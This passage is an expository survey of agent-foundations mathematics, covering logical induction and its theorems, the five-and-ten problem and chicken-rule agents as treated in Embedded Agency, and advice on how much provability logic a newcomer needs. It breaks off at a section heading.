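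Suppose a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Until the sentence appeared on the list, the trader would be losing money in some plausible worlds. After that, each share would be worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth would rise by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once φ ∨ ψ is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

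The criterion allows traders to make money, as long as no trader can make an unlimited amount at limited risk.

### Setting prices against one trader

Suppose a market has one sentence and one trader that buys 0.6 − p shares at price p. At 0.4 the trader buys 0.2 shares, and at 0.9 it sells 0.3. If the market sets the price at 0.6, the trader makes no trade and gains nothing.

To find such a price in general, we look for one that stays the same when we add the trader's order to it and replace the result by 0 if it is negative or by 1 if it is above 1. Here p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6 for every p, so 0.6 is the only unchanged price. If a trader instead buys one share at any price, the only unchanged price is 1. The trader still buys at that price, but pays $1 for a share worth at most $1.

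With k sentences, the adjustment maps a k-dimensional cube to itself. The adjustment is continuous because the trader's orders are continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At the fixed-point prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it gains nothing in any world.

Now suppose the trader switches abruptly, buying one share below 0.6 and selling one at 0.6 or above. The adjustment sends every price below 0.6 to 1 and every other price to 0, so there is no fixed point. At any price, the trader gains more than 40 cents either if the sentence is true or if it is false. For example, at 0.5 it gains 50 cents if the sentence is true, and at 0.7 it gains 70 cents if the sentence is false.

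The fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) on day n in any world. Such prices exist because orders are continuous, so any prices close enough to the fixed point meet this limit. A machine can check each candidate because the order involves only finitely many sentences. With these daily limits, the trader's total gains stay below $1.

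### Combining every trader into one

This method defeats a single trader, so the algorithm next merges all efficient traders into one. If it just added their orders, one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. To prevent this, it gives each trader a budget of b dollars.

Suppose a trader with a budget b of $10 has already lost $7 in some plausible world, and today's order could lost another $6 there. The trader can lose only $3 more, so the algorithm halves the order. It does this calculation for every plausible world and uses the smallest fraction. If a trader's losses never reach b in any plausible world, the algorithm leaves its orders unchanged.

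To list all efficient traders, the algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows, and counts the order as zero if the program has not produced a valid one by then. Trader k starts on day k. For each budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, the combined trader includes a copy of trader k with that budget, scaled down by 2^(−k−b). A copy can lose at most b dollars before scaling, so the combined trader can lose at most

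Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

On day n, only the first n traders are active. For each of them, all budgets above some computable size have the same effect, so the sum can be computed in finitely many steps.

Each day, the algorithm works out the combined trader's order as a function of the coming prices and then searches for prices that hold its gain to 2^(−n). The proof that this gives a logical inductor is short:

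1. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses would have a limit, so a copy of it with a large enough budget would trade in the same way and exploit the market too.
2. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and loses at most $2 on all the others, so its own gains would be unlimited.
3. But the prices keep its total gain below $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

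The list of theorems affects the prices only through the budgets. A trader that keeps betting against theorems runs out of money once they appear on the list, while a trader that bets on them can continue.

### Convergence and timely learning

The proofs that an inductor's prices behave well all describe a trader that would exploit the market if they did not. For convergence, suppose the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it when it was high, for a profit of at least 20 cents per cycle. It must never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the next, its possible losses would have no limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market. (The actual trader buys and sells gradually near the two thresholds to keep its orders continuous.)

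Similar traders make the limiting prices consistent. For instance, if PA refutes φ ∧ ψ, the limiting price of φ ∨ ψ is the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ. Otherwise, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day.

A simple program could achieve convergence alone by pricing every sentence at 0 and raising a sentence's price to 1 when it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which they call provability induction. If a program can write down each theorem φₙ in a sequence φ₁, φ₂, … in time polynomial in n, then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

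The trader behind this result buys a share of φₙ whenever its price on day n is below 1 − ε, waits until φₙ is on the list, and then looks for another sentence priced that low. Each purchase risks at most $1 and gains at least ε. Checking whether a sentence follows from the list may be slow, so the trader spends only its allowed time on this each day. The wait can be immensely long, but the trader still counts as exploiting the market because the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

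For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. The day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows, even though running the program on n would take far longer than n days. The prices of the three outcomes also approach a total of 1, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying one share of each when the total is below 1 and selling one of each when it is above 1.

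### Digits of π and calibration

Provability induction does not cover distant digits of π, because some claims about them are true and others false. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows too fast with n for anyone to calculate the digit by day n. Suppose no efficient method of choosing among these sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, selects a set in which the proportion of true sentences differs from one tenth. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

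If the price kept falling below 7 cents, a trader could buy on those occasions, holding only one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases are an efficient selection, so about a tenth of them pay. A hundred shares would cost less than $7 and return about $10. Each sentence's price still converges to 0 or 1. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the digits are unpredictable in this sense.

An inductor is also calibrated. In a sequence of sentences that PA can settle, the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents on their own day (day n for the nth sentence) converges to about 80 percent, if it converges at all.

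We can prove this with a trader that buys in batches. Suppose the true proportion is 90 percent. A simpler trader that bought every share offered at 80 cents would gain 10 cents per share on average, but it might hold a growing number of unsettled shares, so its possible losses would have no limit. The batch trader limits its losses by scaling down its orders so that each batch costs less than $1, and by waiting until every sentence in a batch is settled before starting the next. It also makes each batch at least as long as the whole sequence before it, so that about 90 percent of the batch is true. Each batch therefore gains about an eighth of what it cost.

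The condition that the proportion converges is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is right for each claim, but after a block of a billion true claims, the average price is far below the proportion of truths. When the proportion doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that the two come close to each other infinitely often.

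### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is provably equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". χₙ would be true and worth $1 if that price were 0.7, but false and worth nothing if it were 0.9.

The price of χₙ on day n approaches 0.8. If it kept falling below 0.8 − ε, a trader could profit by buying shares on those days, since they would all pay out. If it kept rising above 0.8 + ε, a trader could profit by selling shares then, since they would all turn out worthless. When the price is close to 0.8, traders cannot react sharply enough to profit, because their orders must be continuous.

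The price on any day is still a definite number, so χₙ is either true or false. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by randomizing. An inductor's prices involve no randomness, but they fall just above or just below 0.8 in a pattern that no efficient trader can use. By the calibration theorem, if the proportion of true χₙ converges, it converges to 80 percent.

### The consistency of PA

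If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, each sentence "no PA proof with at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction" is a theorem. A program can write these sentences down quickly even if f grows very fast, so by provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1. This can happen long before anyone could find the proofs. The same argument works for ZFC if ZFC is consistent. For any efficiently listed sequence of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n also approaches 1, however long the shortest proofs of contradiction are.

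If PA is sound, the price of the full consistency sentence, ¬□⊥, instead converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, like the price of every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

The price cannot approach 0, because a trader with $1 could exploit the fall. The trader would spend 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares for $1 in total. PA never refutes the sentence, so in some plausible world all those shares are worth $1 each. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price cannot approach 1 either.

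A more careful version gives a lower bound of C · 2^(−K(φ)) on the limiting price of any φ that PA does not refute, where C is a fixed positive number, so simpler sentences have a higher minimum price. If we add symbols to the language that stand for unknown bits, the limiting prices also dominate Solomonoff's mixture M, up to a constant factor.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain that if a reasoner became certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this check", and its limiting beliefs were consistent with each other, no program could approximate those beliefs. They therefore consider it too strong a requirement that a reasoner become certain that PA is consistent after checking more and more proofs without finding a contradiction.

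### The self-trust theorem

Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Let φₙ be a sentence that a program can write down efficiently, and let pₙ be a probability. Roughly, the self-trust theorem states that on day n, a logical inductor's probability for φₙ, given that the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be above pₙ, is at least pₙ.

The exact statement uses a soft cutoff w. It is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ, rises in proportion above that, and is 1 once the later price reaches pₙ + δₙ, for a small positive δₙ. Then

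Eₙ[φₙ · w] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[w].

Here φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and Eₙ is the expected value according to day n's prices. The sign ≳ means any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

A trade across two days shows why this holds. Let p be 0.9. Contract A pays w dollars if φ is true, and contract B pays w dollars whether or not φ is true. Suppose A costs 40 cents today and B costs 50 cents, although by the theorem A should be worth at least 45 cents.

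1. Today, the trader buys one A for 40 cents and sells 0.9 of a B for 45 cents, keeping 5 cents.
2. On day f(n), it sells w shares of φ. If w is positive, the price is above 90 cents, so this brings in at least 0.9w dollars, which covers what the trader owes on B.
3. If φ turns out true, the trader owes w dollars on those shares, and A pays exactly that. If φ is false, neither pays anything.

The trader keeps at least 5 cents either way. If such gaps kept appearing, it could repeat the trade indefinitely while limiting how many contracts it has open at once.

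The soft cutoff is necessary in the second step because the trader must sell w shares on day f(n), and its order must be continuous in that day's price. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would be false. For example, let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Given that this price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the right conditional probability today is 0, not 0.5.

### How this fits with Gödel's and Löb's theorems

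If PA is consistent, an inductor's limiting price for a sentence is 1 exactly when PA proves the sentence, so complete certainty is subject to the same restrictions as proof. The table applies when PA is sound and does not prove φ.

| Sentence | PA | Logical inductor over PA |
|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols | proves each case, perhaps at great length | price on day n approaches 1 |
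| PA has no contradiction of any length, ¬□⊥ | no proof, by Gödel's second theorem | price settles strictly between 0 and 1 |
| □φ → φ | no proof, by Löb's theorem | price settles strictly between 0 and 1 |

The self-trust theorem concerns later prices, not proofs, so it does not conflict with the last row. If the box meant "the later price is above 0.9", it would fail the second derivability condition, as probabilities do, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem would not apply.

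Self-trust is also weaker than the reflection principle because it is approximate, holds only for large n, and allows today's prices to disagree with later ones about sentences that refer to those later prices. The theorem gives a precise sense in which a reasoner can trust its future opinions, but it does not let an agent prove that its successor's actions will be safe.

### Running time, convergence and action

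The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists programs and rational prices. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a restricted version with fast traders, a narrow subject and standard methods for finding approximately stable prices. They had not yet tested such a version.

The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from finitely many mistakes. No computable function bounds how long we must wait for an accurate price on each provable sentence. This is the most serious weakness for anyone who wants to rely on an inductor's prices to answer one important question.

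The criterion doesn't cover decisions either. An inductor has no way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a choice. An agent comparing its options must consider actions it will not take. If PA can prove that the agent won't take an action, the price of "the agent takes this action" goes to 0, and the theorems do not ensure that prices conditional on that sentence are reasonable. These conditional prices may be reasonable before the proof appears, just as, before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if it were false.

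Recent work treats logical induction as one part of a larger theory. Demski and colleagues hope to use a version of it in their 2025 work on agents that trust their successors, but the theorem they want is still a conjecture. In 2026, Levine proposed using it for programs that read each other's code. FairBotₖ either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or doesn't, whereas an inductor would give a probability before any proof was available. This would be useful, but the program would still need a rule for acting on a probability of, say, 0.7. The theorems about logical induction also concern long sequences of sentences, not a single match.

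### The logic a reader needs

| Tool | Where the theory uses it |
|---|---|
| Propositional logic | checking which worlds are plausible |
| Listing programs with time limits | collecting all efficient traders |
| Brouwer's theorem | finding prices that leave a trader no profit |
| PA's ability to carry out any finite computation | sentences about programs, prices and short proofs |
| The diagonal lemma | sentences about their own price |
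| Undecidability of provability | ruling out a computable rate of convergence |
| Gödel's second theorem | showing that ¬□⊥ is a sentence PA does not prove |
| Kolmogorov complexity | the minimum price of a sentence PA does not refute |

The first three are enough to follow the algorithm and the proof that it works. None of the trading arguments uses provability logic, the modal fixed-point theorem or Löb's theorem. Even the result about PA's consistency needs only the fact that PA can check finitely many short proofs. A reader needs Löb's theorem to compare self-trust with the reflection principle, but not to prove the self-trust theorem.

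## Reading Embedded Agency alongside the results it summarizes

Many newcomers first meet these results in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that contains almost no formal proofs. It began as a series, whose first part, *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), appeared on 29 October 2018. In Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, MIRI has recommended *Embedded Agency* since 2019 as the introduction to agent foundations.

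Two characters carry the explanation. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and consists of the same kind of parts. Theories such as AIXI describe Alexei. The survey's four parts ask what a theory of Emmy would need:

- Decision theory: how she can compare actions when her choice is just another fact about her world.
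- Embedded world-models: how she can represent a world larger than her mind.
- Robust delegation: how she can build a smarter successor, or become one, without losing her goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep her parts from working against the whole.

Demski and Garrabrant treat these as one puzzle and approach it out of curiosity. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts of agency. They do not expect future AI systems to be written in second-order logic.

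The survey exists as hand-drawn panels, blog posts and the paper. When an expanded version came out, Bensinger and Demski's *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency* included Demski's admission that the earlier version often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page lists technical readings for each part, including LaVictoire's notes on Löb's theorem.

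### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and looks for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. It finds a proof that if it took the $10, it would get nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because "the agent takes the $10" is false, and a false statement implies everything.

This sounds circular, since the statement is false only because the agent found the proof. To see that it really happens, we need the program:

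```
A():  search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      with x and y from {0, 5, 10}
      if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  return A()
```

U is the universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. Suppose for now that the search has no limit. PA then proves each of these lines:

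| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → A() = 5 | the agent's code |
| 2 | A() = 5 → U() = 5 | the universe's code |
| 3 | A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0) | A() has only one value |
| 4 | A() = 5 → P | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □P → P | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | P | Löb's theorem |

The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

There is also a shorter argument. The first half of P is always true, and the second half amounts to "the agent does not take the $10". So P is equivalent to "the agent takes the $5", and the agent takes the $5 exactly when PA proves that it does. That makes "the agent takes the $5" a Henkin sentence, and PA proves every Henkin sentence.

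Demski and Garrabrant give the argument in prose, with Löb's theorem as a displayed formula. The argument goes from "supposing P is provable" to "P is provable", a step that only Löb's theorem justifies. A reader who wrote out nearly the same lines in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* was still "struggling with the validity" of the argument.

*Embedded Agency* also leaves the length of the search vague. The agent spends "some time" searching and takes the $5 if that is enough. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches makes this exact. If the agent reads only proofs of at most k symbols, it takes the $5 for every k above some threshold. If k is too small for any proof of P, the agent takes the $10 by default, so an agent that searches less earns more.

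### Which search order produces the bad proof

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. A fairer agent would accept any proof that assigns a utility to each action, then take the action with the higher utility. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, because the correct values follow directly from the universe's code.

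But bad proofs can be short too. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev adds a long calculation to the branch of the universe that pays 10. The correct proof becomes longer because it has to include the calculation, while the bad proof doesn't need that branch and stays about the same length.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly which search orders fail. The agent can query an oracle for whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, it goes down a list of possible utilities and records the first u for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Suppose the list for the $5 begins with 5 and the list for the $10 begins with 0.

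1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then proves that the agent does not take the $10, and so proves "if it takes the $10, it gets u" for every u.
3. The first u on that list is 0. The agent therefore records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes the $5.

If the list for the $10 began with 10, the agent would record 10 immediately and take the $10. The third step works only because PA can prove how the lists are ordered. Otherwise, PA could not derive "the agent acts on it" from "a proof exists".

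Benson-Tilsen also proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best available action whatever the payoffs are. Every list must begin with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that counts as higher than all utilities. A proof that the agent avoids some action would then give that action the top score. The agent would take an action that PA had proved it avoids, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists.

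### Playing chicken with one's own proofs

Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a rule with the same effect, which Slepnev wrote up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011):

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility u such that PA proves that taking the action yields u.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

If PA is sound, the first step never applies, because applying it would make a theorem of PA false. PA proves from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, which we have just ruled out. The agent therefore compares 10 with 5 and takes the $10.

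Slepnev first wrote that a bad proof would make the theory inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". Suppose the first step checks the $5 before the $10, and PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. PA also proves that such a proof makes the agent take the $10 unless the rule for the $5 applied first. So PA proves that it has a proof that the agent does not take the $5, and hence that the agent does take it. PA has then proved its own inconsistency, which a consistent but unsound theory can do.

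*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) assumes that PA+1 is consistent and uses the diagonal lemma to construct an agent as a formula. The agent first applies the chicken rule. Then it chooses C if PA proves, for some a > b, that C yields a and D yields b, and otherwise it chooses D. If C is taking the $5 and D is taking the $10, this agent is Demski and Garrabrant's program with an unlimited search and the chicken rule added at the start, and it takes the $10. Two such agents also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

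Even here some of the notation was informal. One reader objected that the definition quantified over a and b inside the box, where the diagonal lemma does not allow it. Nisan replied that the line was shorthand for substituting the numerals of a and b into the coded sentence. The agent also requires a proof only for C, and Nisan needed a separate argument for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the labels swapped. The construction covers two actions and does not handle uncertainty.

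No program can carry out the chicken rule's first step, which is also a limit of the rule, because no program can always tell when PA lacks a proof. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) avoids the need for an oracle by having the agent act on the best lower bound it can prove, of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets *at least* u". If PA is sound, the bound holds for the action the agent takes. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $10 once its proof search is long enough to find the bound of 10.

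*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a harder case. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, and action 2 pays $5. The agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that doing so pays $10.

1. Suppose, in PA, that the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 pays $10.
2. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, since it can verify the proof that triggered the choice.
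3. So PA proves that the payoff is $10, and with it PA's own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is nothing.

PA therefore proves that taking action 1 pays nothing, and the agent takes the $5. But PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, so there is no such proof for the chicken rule to forbid. An agent that uses the rule and checks action 1 first also takes the $5. On the chain of worlds from provability logic, this agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where "PA is consistent" is false.

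Probabilities do not remove the problem either. An agent that is certain of its choice gives the alternative probability 0, so conditioning on the alternative means dividing by zero. Adding a little doubt makes the division possible, but it does not make the result sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent always goes left because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

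Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally gives it real data about what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but not about what happens when it takes that action as a policy. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who can read the guard's code would never hire one who steals as a policy.

### Four informal statements and their theorems

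| Subject | Demski and Garrabrant's wording | The theorem | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust | agents are inconsistent if they trust their later selves "because they trust the output of their own reasoning" | if T proves □φ → φ for every φ, where the box means provability in T, then T is inconsistent | "for every φ", and the box's reference to T itself |
| Worlds too large | the amount by which you do worse than expert h "is at most log π(h)" | on every sequence, the mixture's total log-loss exceeds h's by at most −log₂ π(h) bits | the unit, the minus sign and the word "total" |
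| Logical uncertainty | "there are no computable probability distributions consistent with all consequences of sound theories" | if T is consistent and axiomatizable and contains Q, no program computes probabilities that are 1 for T's theorems and 0 for the sentences T refutes | the condition that T contains Q |
| Testing programs | to be sure that a program of length L never prints 0, watch it for BB(L) steps | no computable function of L bounds the first 0 of every length-L program that ever prints one | little, for the worst case |

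Without its quantifier, the sentence about self-trust in *Embedded Agency* seems to rule out reasoners that have been defined mathematically, such as logical inductors and the agents in a descending tower of theories. The survey's remark that existing results cover only limited decision procedures predates the 2025 theorems about UDT by Demski and others.

**Worlds too large.** The theorem generalizes the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor, replacing 2^(−K(μ)) with π(h), the prior weight of hypothesis h. Demski and Garrabrant add that the reasoner will give the expert probability 1, and copy it, before losing more than the bound. That is not generally true, since two experts who always agree keep the same relative weights.

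Embedded Agency correctly warns about what fails when no hypothesis is true. Suppose a forecaster gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses about a fair coin, "60 percent heads" and "40 percent heads". After any number of flips, the odds of the first against the second are 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. That difference never settles, so the forecast keeps swinging between nearly 0.6 and nearly 0.4. The forecaster's total log loss never exceeds either hypothesis's by more than one bit, yet heads come up only half the time when the forecast is near 0.6.

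Richer hypothesis classes can do better. Kusum's predictor with a reflective oracle is calibrated on every sequence, so whether the claim that "probabilities may not be calibrated" holds depends on the class. For agents that act, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct way of embedding AIXI, predicting actions and percepts with a single universal distribution. Earlier writers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails.

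**Logical uncertainty.** The first-order theory of the real numbers is sound and decidable, so a program can correctly assign probability 1 or 0 to each of its sentences. The quoted sentence is therefore false as it stands, although Demski and Garrabrant state the missing condition a few paragraphs earlier. They also describe beliefs that oscillate forever as a reasoner updates on more proofs. They present this as a problem for ordinary Bayesian updating and allow an exception for carefully chosen priors, so it is not a theorem about every computable method, and a logical inductor's prices do converge.

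**Testing programs.** BB(L) is the longest time any program of length L runs before printing its first 0, counting only programs that eventually print one. A computable bound on BB(L) would solve the halting problem. "Embedded Agency" divides BB(L) by the number of programs of that length and concludes that the average case is nearly as bad. The calculation is right, but a single extreme program can produce that average, so it doesn't show how long a typical program needs to be tested. The argument also assumes that nobody can read the programs' code.

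### Which parts stand without the formal results

Readers can understand the problem statements in Embedded Agency without knowing any logic or theorems. For example, they can see why Emmy cannot store her whole world, or why a subsystem that cares only about building stairs might harm a project to build a house. Several of the examples are also self-contained. One concerns quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-looking fraction f of a trusted set of actions. If the average overestimate across the whole set is at most c, counting underestimates as zero, then the chosen action is overestimated by at most c/f on average. Readers can check this bound with arithmetic, and it equals 100c when f is 1 percent.

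Readers can rely on the five-and-ten story as a warning that "if" means something different in logic than in planning, but it is a poor basis for predicting what another agent will do. Changing the default, the order of a list or the strength of the theory can change which bill the agent takes, and readers can't calculate the result from the prose.

The passages on self-trust and logical uncertainty are the most likely to mislead, because they use "trust", "consistent" and "impossible" as technical terms, each for a condition on a particular theory. A reader who takes these words in their everyday sense will conclude that no reasoner can rely on itself or hold sensible beliefs about mathematics, which the theorems do not imply.

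## Deciding how much of the logic to learn

How much logic agent foundations requires is a separate question from whether the field is worth entering, though people often confuse the two. Doubting that the field will make AI safer doesn't remove the need for Löb's theorem in understanding its results, and a proof can use Löb's theorem without being important. The first question is easier to answer because readers can check what each proof uses.

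### What each result requires

| Result | To read the statement | To follow the proof | To extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem | the difference between ⊢ φ and □φ | the diagonal lemma, D1 to D3 | how PA codes proofs, including the proof of D3 |
| Cooperation between FairBots | the Prisoner's Dilemma, the box | Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma | the chain of worlds, the modal fixed-point theorem |
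| Cooperation with limited searches | "for every k above some threshold" | the proof of Löb's theorem with a count of symbols | bounds on proof length |
| The five-and-ten problem | how "if" works in logic | Löb's theorem | provability logic, halting oracles |
| The Löbian obstacle | the reflection principle | Löb's theorem | towers of theories, ordinals |
| Solomonoff's error bound | prefix-free programs, Bayes' rule | logarithms, Kraft's and Pinsker's inequalities | semimeasures |
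| How uncomputable AIXI is | oracles, quantifiers | diagonalization, the halting problem | the arithmetical hierarchy |
| Existence of reflective oracles | programs that flip coins and call an oracle | Kakutani's theorem | topology, learning in games |
| Logical induction | theorems, prices, polynomial time | Brouwer's theorem, listing programs with time limits | probability theory, the diagonal lemma |
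| UDT agents that have no reason to modify themselves | priors, expected utility | comparing the expected utilities of policies | logical induction, decision theory |

The first five rows of the table concern provability and rely mainly on Löb's theorem or a close relative, which none of the last five require. Diagonalization matters in both halves, so it is a better first topic than provability logic.

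### Three places to stop

Someone who only wants to follow discussions can stop at the second column and needs to know only the hypotheses of Gödel's and Löb's theorems, what K(x) measures, and what it would take to exploit a logical inductor. The most useful skill at this level is noticing which theory a box refers to, which the following task tests.

*Task.* A program reports only sentences that Q, the weak theory without induction, can prove. An agent that reasons in PA wants to prove, for a given φ, that if the program reports φ, φ is true. Does Löb's theorem prevent this?

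*Answer.* No. Löb's theorem restricts what PA can prove about provability in PA, but this program reports what Q proves. PA can prove every one of these implications. If the program reported theorems of PA instead, the agent could prove the implication only for sentences that PA already proves.

Someone who wants to use the results, for example to analyze programs that read each other's code, needs to calculate with them and tell when a theorem applies. They should be able to justify each line in the proof of Löb's theorem, evaluate a match on the chain of worlds, and state the hypotheses of Brouwer's theorem. They can accept D3 and Solovay's theorem without learning their proofs.

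*Task.* Let W be a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it. What happens when W plays FairBot?

*Answer.* W's action is □¬FB(W), and FairBot's is □W(FB).

| Program | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot | true | true | false | false |

FairBot and W both defect. W is meant to reward defectors, but it cooperates only if it finds a *proof* that FairBot defects. FairBot defects only because its own proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. The contrary program in the earlier example, ¬□FB(contrary), differs from W only in the position of "not", but it cooperates with FairBot.

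Someone who wants to prove new theorems should choose one row and work through its last column, since nobody needs the whole table. A good sign that they are ready is that they can work out which hypotheses a proof actually uses.

*Task.* The proof of Payor's lemma used D1 and D2. Could a weaker condition replace D2?

*Answer.* Yes. The proof uses D2 only to get from the tautology x → (□x → x) to □x → □(□x → x). A weaker rule is enough for this step: if the theory proves A → B, it also proves □A → □B. If □A means "A has probability at least 0.9", D2 fails, but the weaker rule can hold, because anything that follows from A is at least as probable as A. D1 can also hold, if theorems get probability 1. Provided the theory can prove these facts about the probabilities, Payor's lemma applies to this box, even though the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for it. A result about a realistic reasoner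 would take more work, since a logical inductor's prices are consistent with implication only in the limit.

### How the recommended training has changed

Soares first published MIRI's research guide in 2014. It replaced a longer list of courses on subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, and kept only what was directly necessary for understanding MIRI's active research. In the current version, Soares still recommends a fairly short list of basics: 18 chapters on set theory, four on computability and logic, and five on probability. Readers then pick a topic. Those who choose agents that reason about each other study provability logic, and those who choose self-modifying agents study first-order logic. Category theory and topology are optional. Soares also warns readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away".

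The guide answers only the first of the two questions. Soares says it does not try to justify the research topics and refers readers elsewhere for that.

The guide's 2019 note reverses the order by recommending that readers start with *Embedded Agency* and then use the references to learn more about whatever seems interesting. The note also quotes two answers Scott Garrabrant gives when people ask what mathematics to study. One is that the introductory class in every subfield helped, and later classes helped much less. The other is to learn enough "to understand all fixed point theorems". This advice favors breadth over depth in logic, but it still includes logic, because the diagonal lemma and the modal fixed-point theorem are fixed-point theorems.

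The change in research topics is stronger evidence for learning less provability logic. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that researchers first studied tiling in formal logic because logicians already had good tools for self-reference and probability theorists did not. Reflective oracles and logical induction have since filled much of that gap. In the comments, Demski reports having "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem there.

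*Abram Demski*, a MATS page for people who want Demski as a research mentor, describes a more recent project. The project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other. Applicants need to be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility. The page describes familiarity with logical induction as "a big plus" and doesn't list provability logic.

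Demski estimates an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, while someone with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. This is one mentor's view, but it matters a lot for this topic because in 2024 Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

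Logic and game theory make up only one of the four mathematical sections in Levine's 2026 survey, and Levine advises readers to pick a problem "whose language already feels like home". That is a good reason for a logician to work on bounded versions of Löb's theorem, but not for a probabilist to switch to provability logic.

One can also study the mathematics of alignment without this logic. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course, covers topics including Arrow's impossibility theorem, calibration, AI debate and the off-switch game. Its outline does not mention provability. The course is mostly about learning from human preferences and overseeing AI systems, so it is an alternative to agent foundations rather than a quicker introduction to it.

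### Whether the field is worth entering

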